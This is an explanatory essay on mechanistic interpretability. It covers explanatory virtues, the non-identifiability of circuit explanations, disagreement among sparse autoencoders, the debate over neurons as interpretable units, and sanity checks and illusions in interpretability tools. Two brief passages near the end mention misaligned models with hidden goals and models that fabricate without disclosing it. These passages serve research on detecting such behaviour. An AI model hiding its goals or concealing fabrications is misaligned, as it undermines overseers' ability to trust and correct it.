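On this view, the best explanation depends on the person in two ways. People start with different concepts, so a description that is clear to one may be obscure to another. They also have different goals, and someone who needs a safety guarantee requires more precision than someone who wants to slightly change a model's tone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says a network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision", and add that how to measure precision also depends on people's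 values.

But they don't think the truth about a network depends on who is asking. They hold that each network's behaviour has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure, and that researchers' explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. They argue that it would be miraculous for an explanation that was far from the truth to predict a network's activations layer by layer and survive interventions. This is a good reason to trust an explanation that does both, but it doesn't show that only one explanation could pass these tests.

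Some parts of a network may also be impossible for anyone to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model uses but people could never grasp, and acknowledge that interpretability could fail if such concepts are common. They conjecture the opposite and leave the proof to others.

In their second paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They require every explanation to be causal and falsifiable, and consider three other virtues most important for choosing between explanations.

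- **Simplicity** can mean having few parts, a short description or a short program that generates the explanation. These can rank the same explanations differently.
- **Fruitfulness** is success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation, including practical tasks.
- An explanation is **hard to vary** if nobody can improve it with a small edit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score it as

  log P(data | explanation) − complexity

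Suppose adding an exception for one awkward text to an explanation takes 10 bits to write down but makes the data only 2 bits less surprising. The exception then lowers the explanation's score by 8. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score.

Other virtues include unification (explaining many observations together) and the use of general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list to four methods. Grouping similar inputs or activations into clusters gives a simple, testable account but doesn't identify causes. SAEs do well on accuracy and falsifiability but may be too easy to vary, because researchers can keep adding units without a clear reason and some units hardly affect the model's performance. Measuring an SAE's simplicity by the length of its description, instead of by how few units are active, helped researchers choose its size and avoid unwanted splitting.

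Circuits are faithful and testable, but researchers usually study them one at a time and have few laws that predict which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads are a partial exception because models reuse them for many tasks. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues do best because they measure accuracy and simplicity together and generally give a useful guarantee only when they rely on a causal account.

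These verdicts are reasoned judgements, and another philosopher could rate the methods differently. Accuracy also often conflicts with simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for the best available trade-offs without saying how much accuracy to give up for a simpler account. That presumably depends on who needs the account and why.

### Understanding as something a person can do

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) judge understanding by what it allows a person to do. They describe six groups of abilities and illustrate most of them with a system that ranks job applicants.

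| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | A hiring manager can tell that the output places an applicant tenth |
| Assessing | A rejected applicant can judge whether the decision was appropriate |
| Predicting | A careers consultant can tell whether someone will rank highly |
| Intervening | A developer can change the system to make it fairer |
| Explaining | Someone can describe how the system's parts produce a ranking |
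| Designing | A developer can specify the parts of a system that meets given requirements |

The later abilities tend to be harder, but people should aim for the ones they need. A rejected applicant, for example, doesn't need to be able to design the system. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it in this sense, because the developers never specify how it works.

Speith and colleagues defend their account with four criteria for a useful concept of understanding. Such a concept should make sense to the disciplines that study explanation, cover the different kinds of understanding people need, be measurable in experiments, and clarify how understanding helps achieve aims such as fairness.

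An obvious objection is that someone could repeat an explanation without grasping it, or predict a system's output by luck. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor guessing as predicting. Experimenters can detect parroting by asking people to put an explanation in their own words, and guessing by asking them to predict the outputs for a range of altered cases. They should not rely on people's reports of their own understanding, because people can feel they understand something without gaining any ability.

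The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects that researchers should pursue fairness and similar aims directly and stop trying to define understanding. Speith and colleagues answer that different aims often require the same abilities, so those abilities are worth studying in their own right. They don't claim to have defined what understanding really is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people can learn to predict a system just by watching it. A person who has used a chatbot for years might predict its answers better than a researcher who has studied its circuits. On the abilities account, that user has one kind of understanding, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say the user has no mechanistic explanation.

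### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Barez and colleagues recommend four tests with human participants. In three of them, people use explanations to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, identify the cause of its errors, or propose fixes. In the fourth, several people describe the same component to see whether they agree. Such studies are expensive, and the results depend on the participants' expertise.

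*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a prediction test with 28 volunteers. GPT-4 wrote the explanations about its own answers, so the study doesn't test mechanistic explanations.

Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. For example, the original question might be whether all birds fly, and the related one whether some do. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

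| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Correct predictions when the new question added context | 76% | 82% |
| Correct predictions when it reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, but with 100 questions of each of seven types, an overall gain of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. On questions that reversed an assumption, participants did worse than random guessing, even with the explanation. The large increase in participants' confidence is more worrying. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. If the experimenters had only asked participants how well they understood the model, the explanations would have looked very successful.

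Researchers often save money by using a language model in place of the human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's answers with the help of explanations, and scores the explanations by how much better that model predicts than a copy trained without them. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) treats human judgement as the gold standard and accepts such substitutes only if their judgements correlate strongly with people's.

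Hong and Roth's results suggest caution. With explanations, a weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger model's by about 15. The model judge also matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time.

Studies with real people can also test an explanation too weakly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises earlier experiments that showed people only the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether a description fitted those inputs. Someone who saw ten passages about coffee would approve the label "coffee" and might never learn that the neuron also responds to coffins.

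### Does pluralism supply a standard?

If the right explanation depends on the question, researchers might be able to defend almost any result by choosing a question it answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), how well circuits matched the full model depended heavily on the prompts used. The paper tested circuits in GPT-2 small for working out which person in a sentence receives something. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

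These circuits explain the model's successes well but its failures poorly. A researcher who chose which of the two to ask about after seeing the results could report a nearly perfect explanation, but someone worried about safety would probably need an explanation of the failures. In a case study, adding some omitted attention heads raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Asking only about successes had therefore hidden a gap that researchers could largely close.

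Pluralists can reply that researchers are free to choose the question, but their answer can still be wrong. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a decomposition can fail at all three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly defines a mechanistic explanation relative to a behaviour and a set of examples, but still requires it to identify particular components, show how they fit together, predict new examples and hold up under interventions.

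This view sets a real standard if researchers state their question, inputs and audience before they run the test. Under that standard, anyone who claims to understand the induction circuit must say what they want to know about it and for whom, then identify the parts and activities that answer the question. The intended audience must also be able to use the answer, for example to predict how the model will continue a new repeated passage or what will happen if someone removes a particular attention head.

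The pluralists' reply works less well when people share a question and still disagree. Two safety teams might both want to know why a model fails and study the same circuit, yet one might accept 75% agreement between the circuit and the model on errors while the other insists on 99%. They could choose a threshold based on their purpose if they knew how much harm the unexplained errors might do, but they are often still trying to find that out.

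## Is there one correct explanation of a network?

Two teams could agree on the question and the standard for success and still produce different explanations that both meet it. Statisticians study this kind of problem under the name identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for each unknown quantity. If a receipt shows only that a coffee and a cake cost 7 euros together, you can't work out either price, because the coffee could be 3 euros and the cake 4, or the coffee 2 and the cake 5. With a second receipt showing that two coffees and a cake cost 10 euros, you can work out that a coffee costs 3.

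In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues applied this idea to interpretability and asked whether the field's usual tests allow only one explanation of a given behaviour. They define an explanation as an account of which algorithm the network uses and where in the network it runs. Two explanations are incompatible if they serve the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but disagree about the algorithm or its location, so accounts at different levels of detail don't count as incompatible.

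### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a large model, so Méloux and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible sub-network on its own, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 complete sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

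They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. XOR, for example, can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and there are 56 such formulas at the depth they allowed. They tested two of these formulas with interchange interventions and found 159 placements in the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

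An even smaller network shows how one set of activations can support two readings. Suppose it has two hidden neurons, p and q:

p = a + b

q = max(0, 2a + 2b − 1)

output = 3p − 2q

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each neuron has three levels, so giving it a yes-or-no label requires choosing a cut-off. With a low cut-off for p and a high one for q, p means "a or b" and q means "a and b". Swapping the cut-offs swaps the labels. The output is 1 exactly when "a or b" is true and "a and b" is false, so both readings fit everything the network does on all four inputs.

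An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. If researchers run the network on (0, 1) but give q the value it has on (1, 1), the output is 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as a 0. The first reading predicts this, because the swap makes "and" true, while the second predicts a 1. The first reading also passes every other swap of a single neuron in this network.

Interchange interventions are therefore a stricter test than fitting labels to activations, but in the experiment they still left 159 candidates. Spare capacity is probably part of the reason, because a network with more neurons than it needs can hold the same information in several places, and a swap that works in one place may also work in another. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the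 search that began with algorithms. Training networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, but going beyond four gates did not noticeably lower them further. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

Simplicity did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different algorithm. Competing explanations arose here with ordinary neurons and logic gates, so they do not come only from the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

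The totals probably exaggerate the conflict, however. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but a network might compute "a or b" in two places. Both explanations would then be true but incomplete. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. By the standard of the test, the network implements both, so researchers can't use the test to determine which one it implements, which is usually what they want to know.

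It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But those layers were as narrow as the XOR network, so this is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters. Such models have more room for rival explanations, but they also learn a huge number of tasks, and in the small networks, training on extra tasks left fewer rivals. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

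### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can train several SAEs on it and compare the results. The sum that an SAE learns for an activation x is

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction belonging to one unit and each f says how active that unit is. Training rewards the SAE for a close match and for using few units at a time.

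Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) gave an example of feature splitting, where a larger SAE replaces one unit with several narrower ones. In a small SAE, one unit responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three units for base64. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

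Feature splitting by itself is compatible with one correct explanation. "Dog" and "terrier" are both good categories, and they fit together because a terrier is a kind of dog. Feature absorption is harder to reconcile with one correct explanation. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a unit that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", where a separate unit for "short" was active.

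The reward for using few units can produce this gap. Suppose the model represents "short" with two directions, one for the word and one for its first letter. An SAE with a separate unit for each has to use both:

x ≈ d_short + d_S

If the unit for "short" learns the combined direction d_short + d_S, the SAE can rebuild the same activation with one unit instead of two, which makes it sparser with no loss of accuracy. The "starts with S" unit then doesn't activate on "short". This exception comes from how researchers trained the SAE, and the model itself may treat "short" like any other word that begins with S.

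Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger SAEs at least arrive at the smallest possible units. They trained a second SAE on the directions that the first one had learned, and it split many units into simpler ones, such as a unit for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Here too, an SAE can activate one unit instead of three by giving the combination its own unit, which is worthwhile if the combination comes up often enough. Leask and colleagues also moved units from larger SAEs into smaller ones, and some of these units added information that the smaller SAEs had missed. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain units that researchers can break down further, so making SAEs bigger doesn't lead towards a single list that is both complete and made of basic parts.

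Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different units. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the units were shared across seeds. An older SAE design was more stable than the newer one that most researchers then preferred. Paulo and Belrose concluded that people should treat the units as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

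A low overlap doesn't prove that the units are false. If a model has far more features than an SAE has units, two SAEs could each find real features and still produce different lists. But absorption and the Einstein unit show that the lists also divide the same material differently, and the training objective affects where the divisions fall.

### Are the neurons the right units after all?

All this would matter less if researchers didn't need to learn a new set of units. An MLP's design already divides it into neurons, because it applies its nonlinear step to each one separately. Researchers turned to SAEs because the neurons looked uninterpretable, and superposition seemed to explain why.

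In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this had been a mistake. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced some of the best-known evidence for superposition, and he now thinks he and his colleagues misread that evidence.

The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron detects a single feature in seemingly unrelated inputs.

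This account could be right, but almost any two pictures have something in common, and a shared property is easier to find after seeing both. A good test would be to show the network other V shapes, as well as cats and cars without a clear V, and see whether the neuron responds as the account predicts.

Cammarata has also changed his mind about a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. They thought this stored the car signal for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. The first point is a stronger argument than the V shape, because a signal that the network never recovers isn't stored in any useful sense.

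His retraining experiments are even stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After he made architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of them were, with the same model size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the unrelated things they should have combined if superposition were the main cause of hard-to-interpret neurons.

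For language models, he explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from its old one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated because they wouldn't see how each one led to the next.

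### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, seem to be a very large advance on earlier work. About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. That same year, Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

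These figures don't measure the same thing, partly because they come from different models. Anthropic's model had only one layer, and the OpenAI project studied GPT-2 XL, from 2019.

The tools have also improved. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that an automated tool had labeled with unrelated functions. In many of those cases, the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

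Finally, the count depends on whether researchers treat a neuron as one thing or two. A neuron can produce positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. A neuron with one function at each pole would count as two clean poles, though others might call it polysemantic. The count also depends on how weak an activation researchers include. At its weakest activations, the *Titanic* neuron responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the choice of threshold changes the score, and that he doesn't think a single score is very important but included one because early readers felt lost without it.

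Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count the concepts that a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, but an automated description of when it fires doesn't include the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

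The John neuron has two functions when described by its inputs and one when described by its output. Both descriptions are accurate, so agreeing that neurons are the right units wouldn't be enough to give each neuron a single correct description.

### Goodfire's companion study

The essay presented a working hypothesis. Three weeks after it drew wide attention, colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, known as experts.

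They switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations each time the model ran, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced how other parts of the network drive each neuron and use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways.

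- Using a description, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulated activations based on the description repaired 73% of the damage that came from removing the neuron, out of the damage that such a simulation could repair. This applies where the neuron fires strongly.
- The descriptions allowed the researchers to produce text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

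The last test is the most convincing, since someone who was wrong about what a neuron responds to would struggle to write text that activates it so strongly. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because the misleading label "coffee" that Ronge and colleagues examined would probably do well on the same test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already returned to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, and used them to trace circuits. If researchers can get equally sparse descriptions without training an SAE, they avoid the seed problem, because the neurons do not change between runs of the analysis.

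According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata found that SAEs mostly recover copies of existing neurons. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's result. If most units were copies of neurons, SAEs trained with different seeds should share far more than 30% of them. Cammarata's finding may therefore hold only for some models or kinds of SAE.

### What the critics dispute

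*Media Monitor* also summarises the objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who helped to develop interchange interventions, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

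Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the finding is not a complete solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The companion study answers part of Potts's first complaint, because it replaces impressions with tests that the neurons could have failed, but it does less to address his second. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since they concern different things. Someone can know what most neurons respond to and still not know how they work together. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and labeling each neuron reveals little about what any pair does.

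inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons have to work together. The post applies Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models and asks how many neurons each model needs to stay within it. Larger models in a family need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, nobody could follow how they combine to produce one word without a further, shorter description, and there might be many ways to write it.

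In the post, inneratom-ai also questions how typical Goodfire's model is. Goodfire left untouched one expert that is always switched on. When that expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of neurons in use under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% in the original calculation. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this is true of Goodfire's model, and notes that the model's router depends much less on what the token is.

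The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen before, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. Two descriptions of a neuron that agree on ordinary text may disagree on such inputs, so testing on them could rule out some rival descriptions. It could also reveal functions of the neuron that no current description includes.

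### Clear neurons, tangled connections

Even if every neuron were perfectly clear, the connections between neurons would still need explaining. Neurons in different layers affect each other through the running sum described earlier, a vector with far fewer entries than the network has neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in this shared vector but not in the neurons. One reason is that signals overlapping everywhere would create too much noise. Another is that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are MLP neurons, while heavy superposition in the neurons should have produced more.

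Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take the more traditional view that neurons are polysemantic. They also describe a problem that would remain even if researchers had found the perfect set of features. All the features write to and read from the same narrow vector, so their directions overlap and the weights appear to connect unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they linked were never active together.

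A researcher could draw one diagram with every connection in the weights and another with only the connections the model uses. The full diagram is accurate for every possible input but includes many links that do nothing useful, while the smaller one is easier to read but depends on which texts the researcher tried. Turner and colleagues hope to identify the interfering weights and remove them, which would leave a sparser model closer to the circuits that training produced. They are working with a one-layer model, so this is still some way from a test on a commercial system.

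### Why the same results divide reverse engineers and pluralists

A reverse engineer can take these rival explanations as a sign that the tests are too weak, and conclude that researchers should keep adding requirements until one explanation remains. When a lookup table satisfied the first definition of parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues added a requirement that ruled it out. Swapping activations likewise rules out one of the two readings of p and q. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out.

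Nobody has shown that adding requirements would leave exactly one explanation. It could leave several, or none, as Gao's strictest tests currently do. An extra requirement can also make an explanation less true to the model, as happens with SAEs. Researchers added sparsity partly to choose between the countless ways of dividing up an activation, but sparsity produces absorption.

A pluralist can accept both the broad base64 unit and the three narrow ones as correct, because someone monitoring a model might prefer the broad unit, while someone investigating an error might need the narrow ones. The same reasoning applies to SAE units and Goodfire's neurons.

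The XOR experiment is harder for pluralists to account for, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, so the rival explanations can't all be answers to different questions. A pluralist could reply with an example from the same paper. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different terms but predict the same experimental results, and physicists don't have to choose between them. But physicists can translate one formulation into the other. Researchers usually have no such translation between two explanations of a network, so they can't be sure that both would predict the same result for an intervention nobody has tried.

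The disagreement matters in practice when someone wants to change a model. Suppose a developer finds a circuit for a dangerous ability and deletes one of its connections. If the network contains other circuits that can do the same job without that connection, as the XOR network might, the ability survives.

The developer would only need to find a part that every working circuit needs, without knowing which circuit is correct. Similarly, the receipt for 7 euros rules out a coffee that costs 8, even though it doesn't show the coffee's price. Researchers who can't narrow the candidates to one can still report what all of them have in common, provided they have looked for more than one.

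## Can current tests tell a true explanation from a false one?

Having several candidate explanations matters less if researchers can reliably reject the false ones. They can check whether a test rejects false explanations by applying it to cases where they already know the answer. Sutter and colleagues did this with untrained networks, which contain no learned algorithm to find, and other researchers have checked several popular tools the same way.

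### Explanations of untrained networks

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a classifier's decision, were an early target of this check. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that these maps could still look plausible after the model's weights had been randomized. A map that traces a bird's outline may therefore reflect the shapes in the photograph and show nothing about what the classifier has learned about birds.

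SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each.

- One was the ordinary trained model.
- Three had random weights. Of these, one was the model as it stood before training, one had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, and one kept only the trained model's token vectors.
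- The last was a control. It had trained weights, but received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word never looked the same twice.

For each of 100 units per SAE, a language model described what activated the unit. Given new passages with some tokens marked, it then used the description to judge whether the unit was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

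An SAE can find interpretable units in a random network because the network does not erase its input. A trace of a rare word like "serendipitous" can survive a pass through random layers. The SAE can find a unit for that word, and a language model can describe the unit correctly, but the description is about the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks add sparse structure of their own. They leave open whether this added structure matters more than what survives from the input.

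Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the versions when they instead measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, while units from random models tended to respond to only one or a few. SAEs therefore seem to capture something that training adds, but the usual average scores don't reflect it.

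In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each unit is active, and a decoder, which holds each unit's direction. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their starting values. If an SAE has to learn the right units to score well on the standard metrics, these restricted SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones.

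| Measure | SAEs with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automated descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Match between single units and known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precision of edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is weakened because each direction in the SAEs with limited movement could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. But the fully frozen versions also remained competitive for at least one popular SAE design.

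Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time and some much more common than others. All four SAE designs scored about 0.71 for rebuilding the activations, but one recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its units are wrong. The exact percentages may not carry over to real networks, because the researchers built the data on the assumption that the superposition hypothesis is true.

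### Illusions in trained networks

A test can support a false explanation even when the network is trained and so contains something to explain. Researchers use the term "interpretability illusion" for an explanation that looks valid but doesn't reflect the network's computation. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported such illusions about individual neurons in 2021.

Interventions can produce illusions too. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues studied one that can arise when researchers patch only part of an activation, such as its component along a single direction. Suppose a model reads "The Colosseum is in" and researchers replace its activation along one direction with the value from a sentence about a landmark in another city. If the model now names that other city, the direction appears to store the landmark's location. But the patch may have worked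 by switching on a pathway that the model does not normally use for this task. The false link between gender and verb forms that Sutter and colleagues constructed arises in much the same way.

A successful patch therefore shows that researchers can change the answer by this route, but not that the model itself uses it.

### Descriptions that may only repeat the input

Some newer tools use a second language model, a verbaliser, to describe a model's activations in words. These tools would be most valuable if they revealed something about the studied model that its input doesn't already contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two of them do. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model, which then continues a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a language model to answer questions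 about activations.

Earlier evaluations tested whether verbalisers could state facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. Li and colleagues added a baseline that gave the same language model the text and the question, but no activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. Access to the activations gave no advantage on average, so a verbaliser could score well by working out what the text said and answering from its own knowledge. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. When the reconstruction used activations from every token, the results were comparable to LIT's on most of the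 tasks.

A better test needs facts that only the studied model has learned. Li and colleagues invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and trained the studied model, but not the verbaliser, on these facts. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser was trained on the facts. A faithful verbaliser should have found none of them in the studied model, but LIT gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but the higher figures suggest that the verbaliser was drawing on its own training.

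These experiments did not cover natural language autoencoders, the tool that helped AI agents find hidden goals in misaligned models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four publicly released versions of that tool. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text that the studied model had read. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but its description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

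The descriptions were still useful. Given only a description, a language model could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can be useful despite containing false claims because the training rewards it for helping to rebuild the activation. A made-up name, for example, might help by conveying that the passage is about someone's real name. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved, but they also contained more unsupported claims and were written less well. Lek and colleagues limited the growth in unsupported claims by rewarding descriptions for capturing a range of compatible activations, and kept much of the gain in usefulness.

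The figure of 76% to 93% is the share of claims that Lek and colleagues count as unsupported, meaning that the text neither states nor implies them. Some of these claims could still be true of the model, since a real discovery about its hidden knowledge would also count as unsupported. A claim that the text does support could come from the shortcut that Li and colleagues described. Checking descriptions against the input therefore can't settle which claims are true of the model, except where a description plainly conflicts with the input.

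To check an explanation, researchers need cases where they already know what is going on inside the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built such tests, which require the tool to reveal hidden knowledge, determine whether a hint misled the model, or catch a fabrication the model did not disclose. Scores on every test rose early in the tool's training, but longer training lowered some of them. A developer who watched only the reconstruction score could easily train for too long.

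### An explanation as a statistical estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead salmon. It recommends that researchers treat any explanation as an estimate from limited data, and report how uncertain it is and what else could have produced the same result.

They begin by choosing the questions the explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error, D. A question might be what the model would output if a certain activation had a different value. The error of an explanation e is then

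L(e) = average of D(the network's answer, e's answer) over the questions

The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. If even the lowest error is high, the researchers have considered the wrong kinds of explanation. If several explanations tie, the researchers should report all of them.

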